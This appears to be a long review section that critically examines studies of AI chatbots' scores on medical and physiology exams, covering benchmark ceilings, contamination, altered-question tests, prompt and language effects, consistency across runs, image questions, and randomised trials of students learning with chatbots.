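The meta-analysis gives an odds ratio of 6.36 for the GPT-4o to o1 group compared with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The older models were already right 59% of the time, so the newer ones cannot have been more than six times as likely to answer correctly, which is how Cheverko and colleagues interpret the ratio.

The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

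odds = p / (1 − p)

An accuracy of 59.3% gives odds of 1.46, and 90.1% gives odds of 9.1, about 6.2 times as high. This is close to the published odds ratio, which comes from a regression. The newer models were about 1.5 times as likely to be right (90.1 / 59.3). For a student, the drop from about 41 wrong answers in 100 to 10 is probably more informative.

Model version explained 55% of the variation between results for OpenAI's models. No other factor tested explained more than 3%, including the questions' source, whether they began with a case, and how likely it was that a chatbot could find them online. The result for online access is only weak evidence that contamination doesn't matter, because the researchers often had to infer from context whether questions were online. They also considered only whether newer models could look the questions up, and did not test whether the questions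 were in the training text.

### Limits of the pooled figures

The researchers did not appraise the quality of the 41 studies because the usual tool for appraising medical education research did not suit such studies. A test with a careless answer key could therefore count as much as a careful test of the same size. Another pooled analysis, *Performance of large language models in medical licensing examinations*, used a checklist for diagnostic test studies and rated most of its studies at low risk of bias.

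Many of the 207 results are not independent, because one study often tested several models on the same questions. The paper describes no adjustment for this, so the intervals may be too narrow.

The comparison between companies is the weakest part of the pooled results. Forty of the 41 studies tested OpenAI's models, while only 12 tested anyone else's, so Gemini's 76% and the 90% for OpenAI's newer models come from different mixes of exams. The other pooled analysis ranked Microsoft's Bing (79%) above Google's Bard and Gemini (70%), the reverse of the order in the table above, but it had only three or four results for each. The OpenAI figures are more dependable. A third analysis, *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide*, put GPT-4 at 83% and GPT-3.5 at 56%.

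Cheverko and colleagues ended their search in August 2025 and published in May 2026. The newest OpenAI models in their table date from 2024.

### Scores in 2026

Large automated tests are more up to date. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026) publicly lists the scores of 95 models on questions from the MedQA benchmark. Its scores for the older models are very close to the pooled ones: 58% for GPT-3.5, 82% for GPT-4 Turbo and 88% for GPT-4o. The small tests run by teachers may be noisy individually, but on average they seem to have measured much the same thing as MedQA.

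OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, has the top score in the Vals AI table at 96.5%, just ahead of GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The top ten models are within 0.64 percentage points of each other. Vals AI drew 2,000 questions from the benchmark, and the 95% interval for a score of 96% on that many questions is about 0.9 points either way, so the order of the top ten means very little. Vals AI last updated the table in April 2026 and has retired the test because scores had reached the ceiling.

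In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models, none of them from the Claude or Gemini series (*From Small to Large*, 2026). Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna shared the best MedQA score, 94.7%, and the researchers could not distinguish between the top four models. Qwen 3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, scored 91.9%, compared with 86.1% for GPT-4 in 2023.

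Scores are lower on MedMCQA, the set of Indian entrance exam questions, most of which ask for a single fact from one of 21 subjects. The best model scored 83.8%, compared with 90% for human experts. The best models now answer most licensing-style cases correctly, but they may score below 95% on a teacher's exam that asks for isolated facts.

### The ceiling

A score of 100% on these tests is unrealistic because some of the questions are faulty. Physicians who reviewed MedQA for *Medmarks* (2026) found questions that can't be answered as written. One depends on a missing ECG, and another refers to a missing summary. Others may have the wrong answer marked as correct. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), raters answered MedQA questions and judged whether anything was missing before they saw the answer key, so that it could not sway them. After seeing the key, they said whether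 it changed their answer.

If a test's answer key is wrong on 3% of questions, someone who always gives the medically correct answer will score 97%. A model can score higher only by agreeing with some of the mistakes, through luck or because it has seen the key. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, all twelve main models missed the same 3.5% of questions. Some of these are no doubt just hard. The researchers looked more closely at those where at least eight models chose the same option that the key marked wrong, as one would expect if the key were faulty.

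Small differences near the ceiling also take a great many questions to detect. Suppose one system's true accuracy is 95% and another's is 97%. For an 80% chance of finding a difference at the 5% significance level, each system needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.97 × 0.03) / 0.02²

which is about 1,500 questions. This assumes that each system answers a separate sample. If both answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones, fewer will do. But even if the better system missed only questions that the other one also missed, the test would need nearly 400.

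Physiology tests typically have 30 to 120 questions, which is enough to identify a poor system but too few to rank good ones. On 40 questions, accuracies of 95% and 97% differ by less than one question. If two systems each answer a separate sample of 40 questions and one has a true accuracy of 95%, a study has an 80% chance of detecting the difference only if the other's true accuracy is about 73% or lower. With 120 questions each, that limit rises to about 84%.

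### Rankings that do not last

Claude came first in both of Agarwal's physiology comparisons, in 2023 and 2025. But it came last in Cho and Sekaran's *Comparison of Large Language Model Performance* (2026), which gave three chatbots 83 sample questions from the UK's specialist neurology exam. Claude got 66 right (79.5%), while ChatGPT and Gemini each got 78 (94.0%).

The statistics suit the design. The authors used a mixed-effects logistic regression, which takes account of the fact that all three systems answered the same questions:

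log-odds of a right answer = system's ability + question's easiness

The statistical model accounts for the difficulty of each question, so it compares the systems on equally hard questions. It estimated that Gemini's odds of answering correctly were 10.84 times Claude's. But Gemini answered 94.0% of questions correctly and Claude 79.5%, so Gemini was only about 1.2 times as likely to be right. The odds ratio calculated from these totals, without adjusting for difficulty, is about 4.

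The regression's odds ratio is larger because it applies to a single question. If Claude has a 50% chance of answering correctly, odds 10.84 times as high give Gemini a 92% chance. If Claude's chance is already 99%, the same ratio adds less than one percentage point. An exam contains many easy questions, so the average gap is much smaller than a reader might expect from the odds ratio.

The authors also ran McNemar's test as a check, and its results are simpler. ChatGPT was right and Claude wrong on 13 questions, while the reverse was true of one. Gemini was right and Claude wrong on 14 questions, and the reverse was true of two. Both differences remain significant after correction for three comparisons, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

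A difference in settings is a more likely explanation. The authors list ChatGPT and Gemini as running in "thinking mode", in which a model works through a problem before it answers, but list Claude only as Opus 4.6. In Vals AI's table, Opus 4.6 with thinking scored 95.4% on MedQA, about a point behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. The previous version, Opus 4.5, scored 95.9% with thinking and 93.2% without. If Claude ran without thinking in the neurology test, that might explain some of the 14.5-point gap, but judging by the MedQA scores, probably not all of it.

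The other version labels are also uncertain. The paper gives no version number for Gemini. It reports testing ChatGPT 5.5 on 17 April 2026, but the newest OpenAI model in Vals AI's table, updated the day before, is GPT 5.4. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter about AI benchmarks, listed new record scores for GPT-5.5 on 25 April. The researchers may have had early access, or the label or the date may be wrong. They also don't report whether web search was on, which matters because the sample questions are public.

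The order of systems can also depend on the exam and its language. In *Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 thinking*, Niu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the two models on four papers from a Chinese exam for laboratory staff, with web search off. DeepSeek-R1, the older model, did significantly better on three of them. Across all four, it answered 92.0% of questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 88.7% for ChatGPT. The papers contain 3,909 questions in total (the article mistakenly gives 3,879), enough to detect a gap of that size. On the English questions in Vals AI's table, GPT 5.4 scores higher than DeepSeek-R1, 96.1% to 90.8%.

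### What exactly was tested

The same chatbot can score differently depending on whether it uses reasoning. Vals AI recorded 92.1% for Grok 4 Fast with reasoning and 75.4% without it, a slightly larger gap than the one between GPT-4o (88.2%) and the cheaper GPT-4o Mini (72.4%).

The way a test is run can affect scores even more. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 43.3% on MedQA in Vals AI's table and 89.9% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, most likely because Vals AI's test failed to recognise many of its answers. Command R+ scored 2.65% in the same Vals AI table, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Vals AI notes that the model had trouble following the required answer format and occasionally left out the letter.

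The scores reported for OpenAI's o1 are also hard to reconcile. The other table gives o1 96.5%, but in *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that o1 pro, a version with extra computing power, got 253 of 321 licensing questions right (78.8%). GPT-4o and o3-mini also got 253 right, and DeepSeek-R1 got 297. The team tested the models in early 2025, and the article appeared in June 2026.

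Comparisons also mix free and paid products. *Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot, and Gemini performance versus students* (2025), a neuroscience study, compared the free version of Copilot and Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's lighter models, with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such a result may help a student choose among those products, but it can't show which company has the best model.

Companies also update their models without notice, so the same name may refer to a different system a month later. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore recorded the exact model identifier and the time of every request. Repeating a test once is not enough to reveal an update, because answers vary even when the model hasn't changed. When Funk and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same 450 questions three times, it answered about 15% of them correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others.

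Two reporting checklists published in 2025 are meant to make such studies easier to interpret. TRIPOD-LLM covers research on language models in health care, and CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. Researchers following either checklist should report the model, its version and how they prompted it. CHART also includes the dates of the queries. Most items on both checklists apply to exam studies, although neither was written mainly for them. Cheverko and colleagues call for similar standards in exam studies, including a statement of where the questions came from and whether they were available online. Following either checklist would have made clear which versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT were tested on the neurology exam, though it would not make a 40-question test as informative as one with 1,500 questions.

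## Experiments that change the question or how it is asked

A student who understands why over-breathing makes the blood alkaline should still get a question about it right if the woman in the question becomes a man, or if the examiner asks for a written answer, and so should a chatbot. If a chatbot's score falls after a change that leaves the physiology intact, part of the original score probably came from something else, such as memory of the question or clues in the options.

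An altered question may be harder than the original, in which case students would lose marks on it too. This is possible even when the change is small. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, cite earlier work in which swapping the brand and generic names of drugs cut models' scores by up to 10%. Students could lose marks after this swap too, because many know only one of a drug's names.

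### Questions about an invented gland

Griot's team tested models on a fictional gland, the Glianorex. A physician invented it and wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the account into a textbook of about 35,000 words. The two models then wrote 488 four-option questions from the textbooks and translated them into French. Since nobody could have studied the gland, a test-taker relying only on medical knowledge should score close to 25%.

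The models averaged 64%. Two physicians who tried 100 of the English questions scored 27% each, and reported that they had mostly guessed.

To find out how the models chose their answers, the researchers gave DeepSeek-V3 the options without the stems. Its accuracy fell from 70% to 46.5%, still well above chance. Its written reasoning on the full and shortened questions showed that it made up facts about the gland, borrowed features of real autoimmune diseases, and used exam technique, such as preferring a specific option to a generic one. Asking it to reason step by step barely changed its score on the full questions.

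The two physicians knew how real glands work, but that didn't help them with the invented one. This weakens the argument that some of this is legitimate physiological understanding, the kind that might let a person infer how an invented gland would behave from how real ones work.

A better objection is that language models wrote the questions. A model given a textbook passage can take the right option from the text but has to make up the wrong ones, which may leave patterns that other models can detect. The researchers ruled out one such pattern, since the options DeepSeek chose were not significantly longer or shorter than the rest. The two physicians also rated the quality of the questions at nearly 7 out of 7, but a human reader could easily miss a statistical pattern. Questions written by teachers may contain fewer clues, so the 64% does not show how a chatbot that knew no physiology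 would do on a real physiology exam.

The result casts doubt on the usual correction for guessing, which assumes that a program without the relevant knowledge scores 25%. Teachers can check their own exams in a few minutes by giving a chatbot the options without the stems. If it scores well above chance, the options reveal some of the answers.

### None of the other answers

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made a smaller change to real questions. They replaced the right option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the changed questions and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68. Six models answered both versions in March and April 2025, with a prompt that encouraged them to reason.

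| Model | Right, original (of 68) | Right, altered (of 68) | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38 |

The paper's text gives the falls for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o in a different order, but the figures above match the counts. The printed confidence intervals are also slightly off. Their limits are all multiples of 1/74, so they probably come from an earlier set of 74 questions. Neither error matters for the large falls, but DeepSeek-R1's fall is less certain. It is significant on McNemar's test only if the model changed from a wrong answer to a right one on at most one question.

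Bedi and colleagues are too strict in arguing that a model that reasoned through the medicine would have done equally well on both versions, because the altered questions can be harder. A test-taker only has to recognise the best option on the original question, but has to reject all the others on the altered one. Clinical questions often ask for the "most likely" diagnosis or the "most appropriate" next step, so the second-best option can look acceptable once the best is gone. The clinician couldn't confirm the new answer in 32 of the 100 questions, which suggests how hard it can be to rule out the remaining options. No students took the altered test, so nobody knows how far their scores would have fallen.

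Many physiology questions would make a fairer test of this kind. In the over-breathing question, carbon dioxide falls and pH rises. The other three options are plainly false whether or not the right one is listed, so a student who understood the mechanism would have little trouble choosing "none of the other answers".

### Hypothetical physiology

*Chatbot responses suggest that hypothetical biology questions are harder than realistic ones* reports a similar experiment by physiology teachers. Crowther, Sankar and colleagues wrote 100 realistic and 100 hypothetical physiology questions in matched sets, so that both kinds tested the same learning objectives. They also wrote matched sets for cell biology, with 88 questions of each kind. Between January and March 2023, they gave the questions to YouChat, Google's Bard and several versions of ChatGPT.

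Most of the hypothetical questions involved something invented, such as a new role for an ion. Others, 26 of the 100 in physiology, described a real thing with a false property. In one example, sodium is more concentrated inside a nerve cell than outside. In real nerve cells the reverse is true, which is why sodium enters when its channels open. With the concentrations swapped, the difference would push sodium out. A student who understands flow down gradients can work this out, even though the memorised rule "sodium rushes in" gives the wrong answer.

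Scores on the hypothetical questions were 13% lower on average. On the ones with false properties, many of the chatbots did about as well as random guessing.

Those questions are hard to write, because the writer has to make clear which properties have changed and which have not. During testing, the researchers found that fewer than 10% of the questions were ambiguous, and they corrected and repeated them. More than half of the 26 questions dealt with two topics, digestive enzymes and the kidney's filtering units, so a weakness in either would have a large effect on the results.

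Crowther and colleagues cite a study in which biology students also scored 7.5% lower on simple questions when the setting was new to them, though novelty made no difference on complex ones. The teachers were using the chatbots as stand-ins for students, to find out whether hypothetical questions make different demands. The 13% fall in the chatbots' scores therefore doesn't show that they understand less than students do.

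In *Designing life science assessments in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a study that used invented genes, ChatGPT did poorly on questions that required it to apply information but well at choosing a method to test a hypothesis. When asked 20 times how an invented protein might disrupt an invented gene, it consistently gave plausible ideas. That is probably the easier task, since a standard mechanism such as blocking a binding site would suit almost any gene.

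### Questions without options

Removing the answer options from a multiple-choice question takes away the clues in them and the chance of a lucky guess. Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, tested two models on 162 clinical cases with and without the options, which numbered up to ten per case. DeepSeek R1, tested in March 2025, got 140 cases right (86.4%) with options and 131 (80.9%) without. Gemini 3 Pro, tested in January and February 2026, got 147 right (90.7%) with options and 144 (88.9%) without.

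Guessing accounts for some of this. Suppose a model really knows the answers it gives without help, and picks at random among ten options on the rest. DeepSeek's score with options would then be

0.809 + 0.191 × 0.10 = 0.828

or about 83%, so guessing explains roughly 2 of the 5.5 points it lost. For Gemini the same sum gives 90.0%, almost its actual score. Gemini's fall of three questions is also too small to be significant on McNemar's test, however the right and wrong answers overlapped.

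Marking may also have affected the scores. A multiple-choice answer can be checked directly against the key, but clinicians on the research team had to judge whether a written diagnosis meant the same as the keyed one. The cases were also public, and the team ran both models through Perplexity, a search platform. Gemini cited an average of 22.5 references per case. Both models may have looked up material that a student could not use in an exam, which would have helped them with and without answer options.

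These experiments suggest that reasoning models lose less accuracy than other models when questions are altered. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini had the smallest falls in Bedi's test, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy barely fell when the answer options were removed. But removing the options is a gentler change than making "none of the other answers" correct, so these results are only loosely comparable. The models in the Glianorex and Bedi tests date from early 2025 or before, so the tests would need to be repeated to establish how much accuracy the systems of late 2026 lose.

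### Contamination

Researchers can test for contamination directly by giving a model the first half of a question and checking whether it completes the rest word for word. They can also compare its scores on questions published before and after its training text ends. Neither method is conclusive, because a model may have memorized an answer but not the wording, and a newer exam may be easier or harder than an old one. Griot and colleagues recommend a variant of the second method, using questions about medical knowledge that didn't exist when the model was trained.

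Bedi's experiment also partly tests for contamination, because the right option, which a model may have memorised, is no longer on the list. But an unfamiliar format would lower the score too, and the experiment can't separate the effect of format from that of memorisation.

Most physiology teachers have tried to prevent contamination instead, as Agarwal's group did in 2023 by writing new questions. Another approach is to keep the answer key secret. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, Strasser, Anschuetz and colleagues used practice questions for the Swiss licensing exam from a website that never displays its key. After students submit the test, the site only shows them whether their own answers were right. GPT-4o scored 84% on these questions, close to the 88% that Vals AI recorded for it on MedQA, whose key is public.

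The Swiss questions also had five options instead of MedQA's four and were not in English, both of which would tend to lower the score. So a leaked key probably added at most a few points to GPT-4o's MedQA score. The Swiss key could leak too, since a persistent student could work it out by trial and error and post it online.

### Asking again

Some studies keep the questions the same and change how they ask them. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in medical education*, gave ChatGPT 49 questions from a Korean medical school exam in preventive medicine and psychiatry. In data from 2023, ChatGPT-3.5 got 28 right on the first attempt, slightly below the student average of 29.5. The researchers then repeated the questions it had got wrong, and its score rose to 40. GPT-4's score rose from 43 to 46. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of "excellent learning ability".

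But they repeated only the questions with wrong answers, so the score could not go down. If a chatbot gets a second try in the same conversation, the repetition may also suggest that its first answer was wrong. The paper doesn't give the wording of the second request.

ChatGPT-3.5 gained 12 marks when it retried the 21 questions it had answered wrongly. Each question had five options, so guessing among the four remaining options would have gained about five marks. ChatGPT-3.5 was therefore probably doing more than guessing. It may have had partial knowledge, like a student who hesitates between two options and picks the wrong one. The students would also have gained marks if they had been allowed to retry only the questions they had missed.

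The reported P value of 0.001 is also weaker evidence than it seems. No answer could go from right to wrong, so a gain of only six marks would have been significant on the paper's version of McNemar's test.

A fair test would have repeated all 49 questions. Some right answers would probably have become wrong, as happened when Funk and colleagues repeated their questions to GPT-4. A student at home without the answer key doesn't know which answers to query, and querying them all may lead the chatbot to change some correct ones.

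### The wording of the prompt

Chatbot users are often advised to give the model a role and ask it to think step by step. This seems to have mattered more for the older models. In *Impact of Prompt Engineering on the Performance of ChatGPT Variants*, Hsieh, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested five OpenAI models on exams from a course on the digestive system in Taiwan. They ran the whole exam five times with the questions alone and five times with a prompt that told the model to act as an expert medical educator and justify its reasoning step by step.

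On the midterm exam, the prompt raised GPT-3.5's score from 59.2% to 69.8% and GPT-4's from 81.4% to 84.6%. The scores of GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1 did not change significantly. The paper gives several conflicting sets of scores for these later models, but in most of them the prompt changes the score by about one point or less.

Newer models may reason step by step without being told to, and o1 was built to do so. They also had less room to improve, since most of their scores were already around 90%. The prompt combined a role with a request for reasoning, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped GPT-3.5. The statistical test compared five runs of the same exam, so the small P values show only that the gain would probably recur on those questions, and its size might differ on another exam.

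A gain of ten points is large enough to make the 2023 physiology studies hard to compare, because they used different prompts. But it doesn't explain ChatGPT-3.5's low score in Agarwal's head-to-head test, because that prompt already asked the model to answer as a professor and explain every option.

### The language of the question

Most models have learned mainly from English text, but physiology teachers work in many languages. The Swiss exam is suitable for comparing languages because professional translators produce every question in German, French and Italian. Strasser and colleagues gave 114 of the exam's questions to five models, ten times in each language. They also gave the instructions either in English or in the language of the question.

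Average accuracy ranged from 64% for Llama 3.3 to 87% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The differences between languages were smaller. The questions were about as easy in French as in German, but the odds of a right answer in Italian were 0.64 times those in German. A model that got 80% of the questions right in German would therefore be expected to get about 72% right in Italian. Italian was the weakest language for every model except Claude.

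English instructions raised the odds of a right answer by a factor of 1.81, enough to raise a model's accuracy from 70% to about 81%. The two Llama models did worst when the instructions were in French or Italian, while GPT-4o and Claude were much steadier. Some of the gap may be unrelated to medical knowledge, because the researchers limited each reply to ten tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. A weaker model that misread an Italian instruction and started to explain itself would have run out of tokens before naming an option.

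Language rarely caused the stronger models' errors. When the researchers repeated GPT-4o's missed questions in German, it got the same 11 wrong whether the instructions were in German or English. Several of the remaining errors by GPT-4o and Claude were failures of logic. In one question, a boy cuts his finger and can't bend either of its two outer joints. Claude correctly explained that both flexor tendons must have failed, but then chose the option with only the deep one.

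The correct answer to some clinical questions also depends on the country. Claude answered that a small child with a first febrile convulsion should go to an emergency centre, while the correct answer in the Swiss key was a same-day visit to the family doctor. Physiology answers should vary less, since the kidney works the same way in every country, although lab reports may use different units.

### The same question three times

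An average score can hide how often a chatbot changes its mind. Suppose two chatbots each get 90% on a single attempt. The first always answers the same 90 questions in 100 correctly and always misses the other ten. The second has a 90% chance on every question, independently each time. Over three attempts, the first will get 90 questions right every time, but the second will manage it on only

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

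or about 73 questions. A student might prefer the first, but its mistakes are harder to catch, because asking again produces the same wrong answer.

In *Consistency over accuracy*, Gürses and Ceylan (2026) tested eleven models on 100 anatomy questions in Turkish from a physiotherapy course. They ran the test three times, at least 12 hours apart, in August and September 2025 to see how consistently the models answered. ChatGPT-5 Thinking answered 98 questions correctly on all three runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 97. Neither gave the same wrong answer three times to any question. ChatGPT-4o was right every time on 85 questions but chose the same wrong option every time on 9.

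The models' shared mistakes don't seem to come from faulty answer keys. Two anatomists who had neither written the questions nor seen the key answered the seven questions that at least five models had missed on the first run. Both chose the keyed option on all seven.

The standard version of ChatGPT-5 did far worse than its Thinking version, answering only about 30 of the 100 questions correctly on all three runs. The likely cause is that the researchers pasted all the questions into one message. ChatGPT-5 got 84% of the first 25 right but only 29% of the last 25. Grok-4 fell from 89% to 55%, while most of the other models barely changed. ChatGPT-5 might have done fairly well if asked one question at a time. Students who paste in a whole past paper, and researchers who upload an exam as a single file, as Agarwal's three users did in 2025, should check the later answers especially carefully.

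In Hsieh's experiment, GPT-3.5 scored between 58 and 60 on all five midterm runs without the special prompt, but it could have got different questions right each time.

A newer version isn't always more consistent. In the Turkish test by Gürses and Ceylan, Grok-3 answered 89 questions correctly on all three runs, while its successor, Grok-4, did so for only 68, probably in large part because it did badly towards the end of the long message.

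### Graphs, ECGs and other images

Much of physiology is taught through figures. For example, a pressure-volume loop plots the pressure in the heart's left ventricle against its volume during one beat, and the width of the loop is the amount of blood the ventricle pumps out. To work out what happened between two printed loops, a student has to see which way the second one has moved or stretched. If the examiner describes that change in words, the student no longer has to read it from the figure.

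Most studies have avoided questions with images or video. Strasser's team excluded 36 of the 150 Swiss questions for this reason, and Gürses and Ceylan used only text. The scores therefore provide little evidence of how well models interpret visual material, a skill that physiology exams regularly test.

Requena, Rizzi and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Accuracy and Concordance of ChatGPT and DeepSeek for Image-Based Questions*, tested it with 218 four-option questions from a Brazilian progress test. Each had one visual element, such as an X-ray, a graph, a table or an ECG. Between March and June 2025, ChatGPT 4.0 and DeepSeek answered every question in full, then without the image, and then with the image and options but no case description. The published counts add up to these scores:

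| Version of the question | ChatGPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Full question | 159 (72.9%) | 142 (65.1%) |
| Image removed | 162 (74.3%) | 149 (68.3%) |
| Image and options only | 107 (49.1%) | 105 (48.2%) |

Both chatbots did slightly better without the image, though the differences were not significant. Requena and colleagues conclude that the chatbots worked almost entirely from the text. That fits the data, but many of the questions may not have needed their images. If the case description already lists the symptoms and test results, a good student could often answer without the picture too. The study did not test students without the images.

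The 49% for images alone is also hard to interpret. Guessing would give about 25%, but DeepSeek-V3 scored 46.5% on the Glianorex questions when given only the answer options. The Brazilian study had no options-only version, so some of the 49% may not have depended on the images. This seems more likely because DeepSeek-R1, a text model that probably got little from the files beyond any printed words and numbers, did almost as well as ChatGPT.

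Few questions had graphs or ECGs, the figures most like those in a physiology exam. ChatGPT correctly answered 13 of the 19 full questions with graphs and 10 of the 14 with ECGs, while DeepSeek correctly answered 10 and 7. The 95% Wilson interval for ChatGPT's ECG score runs from about 45% to 88%, so the sample is too small to show how well either system reads an ECG.

Hsieh's exam also had image questions, and the results show why the control without the image matters. GPT-3.5 reportedly scored 55% on these questions, although it accepts only text. Either the wording contained many clues to the answers or someone supplied a description of the images.

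Newer models score much higher. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 on 793 questions from Japan's 2019 and 2025 national medical exams. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 96.1% of the questions with images and 97.6% of those without, which was not a significant difference. The other three models were significantly less accurate on questions with images, though all three scored above 95% overall.

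The Brazilian results show that a high score on questions with images doesn't prove that a model can read the images. For physiology, a useful test would use graphs, ECG traces and pressure-volume loops whose content students can't work out from the text alone, and give the model each question with and without its figure.

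## Studies of students who learn with chatbots

Most physiology teachers who have tested chatbots conclude that students could use them to supplement ordinary teaching. They base this on the chatbots' exam scores and on grades given to their explanations, but few have tested whether students learn from them. The conclusion is sound only if students learn from the explanations, do better on later exams taken without the chatbot, and catch most of its errors.

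The best test of learning is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who studies with the chatbot, so that the keenest students don't all end up in one group. Researchers usually report the result as an effect size:

effect size = (mean score with chatbot − mean score without) / standard deviation of scores

An effect of 0.25 standard deviations (SD) would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. This is a good result in education. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite a review of 747 trials of teaching methods and programmes in which the median effect was 0.10 SD.

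### Trials in physiology

Sundareswaran, Sinha and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison with textbooks in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models vs. Traditional Textbooks*. They randomly assigned 90 first-year students at a medical college in Guwahati, India, to study new topics for an hour with either standard textbooks or chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. On a 15-question multiple-choice test afterwards, the chatbot group averaged 6.3 and the textbook group 6.7, a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations.

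This doesn't show that chatbots and textbooks are equally good. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.56 SD in favour of textbooks to 0.27 SD in favour of chatbots. The authors planned for a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.45 SD, which would have required about 105 students in each group. With 45 in each, the chance was about 56%. Some of the reported P values are also wrong. On the heart and circulation, the chatbot group led by 2.21 to 1.34. The P value for that difference should be about 0.08, but the paper reports 0.86. The students took the test straight after studying, so the study didn't measure what they remembered later.

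In *ChatGPT as a Learning Tool for Medical Students*, Kalam, Masoud and colleagues (2025) gave 33 first-year students at Georgetown University a ten-question quiz on physiology, anatomy, pathology and pharmacology. Ten students could use ChatGPT during the quiz, 12 could search the web without AI, and 11 could use the course's own slides and textbooks. The groups averaged 9.6, 9.1 and 6.6, respectively. Those scores mostly reflect how quickly each resource supplies an answer. A week later the students took the same quiz with no help, and the averages were 6.2, 5.6 and 4.4.

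The paper concludes that ChatGPT gave no advantage in retention, because the three groups' average scores on the second quiz did not differ significantly (P = 0.118). But the ChatGPT group still averaged 1.8 marks (about 0.9 SD) more than the group that used the course materials. The trial was too small to settle the matter, and the paper reports a power of 43% for the second quiz. Students spent only about 14 seconds on each question in that quiz, so some may not have been trying very hard.

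A Brazilian study of exercise physiology found a much larger benefit. Da Silva Junior, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted learning in exercise physiology*, built a version of ChatGPT that drew on selected physiology texts, set students problems and commented on their answers. Thirty-two physical education students used it for a semester, at least three times a week for 20 to 30 minutes each time. Their scores on a ten-question test rose by 3.38 marks, compared with 1.97 for 32 students who had conventional teaching. The effect size was 0.80.

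Extra practice could explain much of that gain, since the authors did not control for how long each group studied. The experts who chose the chatbot's texts also wrote the test, which probably favoured the students who used the chatbot. The paper describes assigning students to groups by lottery but lists a lack of randomisation as a limitation. It also names GPT-4.5 as the model students used between July and October 2024, months before OpenAI released it.

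Other physiology courses combined AI with other changes to teaching. Xian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Preliminary Evaluation of a Teacher-Supervised AI-Assisted Closed-Loop Learning Model*, randomised 14 whole classes, with 386 students, in an animal physiology laboratory course in China. Seven classes got online preparation, virtual rehearsals of the experiments, and AI feedback that teachers reviewed. They averaged 94.3 in the final exam, compared with 89.1 for the other seven. In the next course, their lead was only 1.6 marks (95% interval about −0.6 to 3.7). The AI feedback may have contributed a lot to the first result or almost nothing. In *Innovative practice research of empowerment of artificial intelligence into blended teaching*, exercise physiology students scored 86.8 after AI-supported, problem-based classes and a control group scored 81.1, an effect of about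 1.2 SD. It is again unclear how much the AI contributed.

### Other medical subjects

Students seem to get more from a chatbot when they already know something about the topic. In *Chatgpt vs traditional pedagogy*, 121 medical students who had never studied urology learned about the adrenal glands from ChatGPT, a lecture or both. On a 30-question test, the median score was 12 for students who had both and 10 for those who had only ChatGPT (P = 0.007). A beginner may not know what to ask and has little to check the replies against.

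*A Seven‐Step Framework for Structured ChatGPT‐Assisted Pharmacology Learning* reports that students who used the framework averaged 1.77 on a quiz, compared with 1.45 for matched non-users, a difference of about 0.8 SD. The users did no better at recalling drug names, and their advantage was largest on questions that required them to connect a receptor to the signals it sets off inside the cell. However, matching can't rule out that the users were more motivated.

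Chatbots may also save time. *Enhancing ophthalmology students' awareness of retinitis pigmentosa* compared two groups of medical students, 142 in total, without randomising them. The ChatGPT group reviewed the material for 24 minutes on average and the control group for 43, but their test scores were similar, at 115 and 111 out of 135. The study didn't test whether the knowledge lasted.

### A week later, without the chatbot

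Contractor and Reyes ran a larger trial of what students retain. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose who could use AI, and about 70% of those allowed to use it did. Everyone then took a short test without help. The group with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD). A week later the difference was 3.9 points (0.21 SD), just short of statistical significance (P = 0.068).

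Students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this cheating accounts for 17% to 22% of the group's lead on that test. Nobody broke the rules in the second session. The results are in line with those of 14 other experiments on AI and learning, whose average effect was 0.19 SD, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29.

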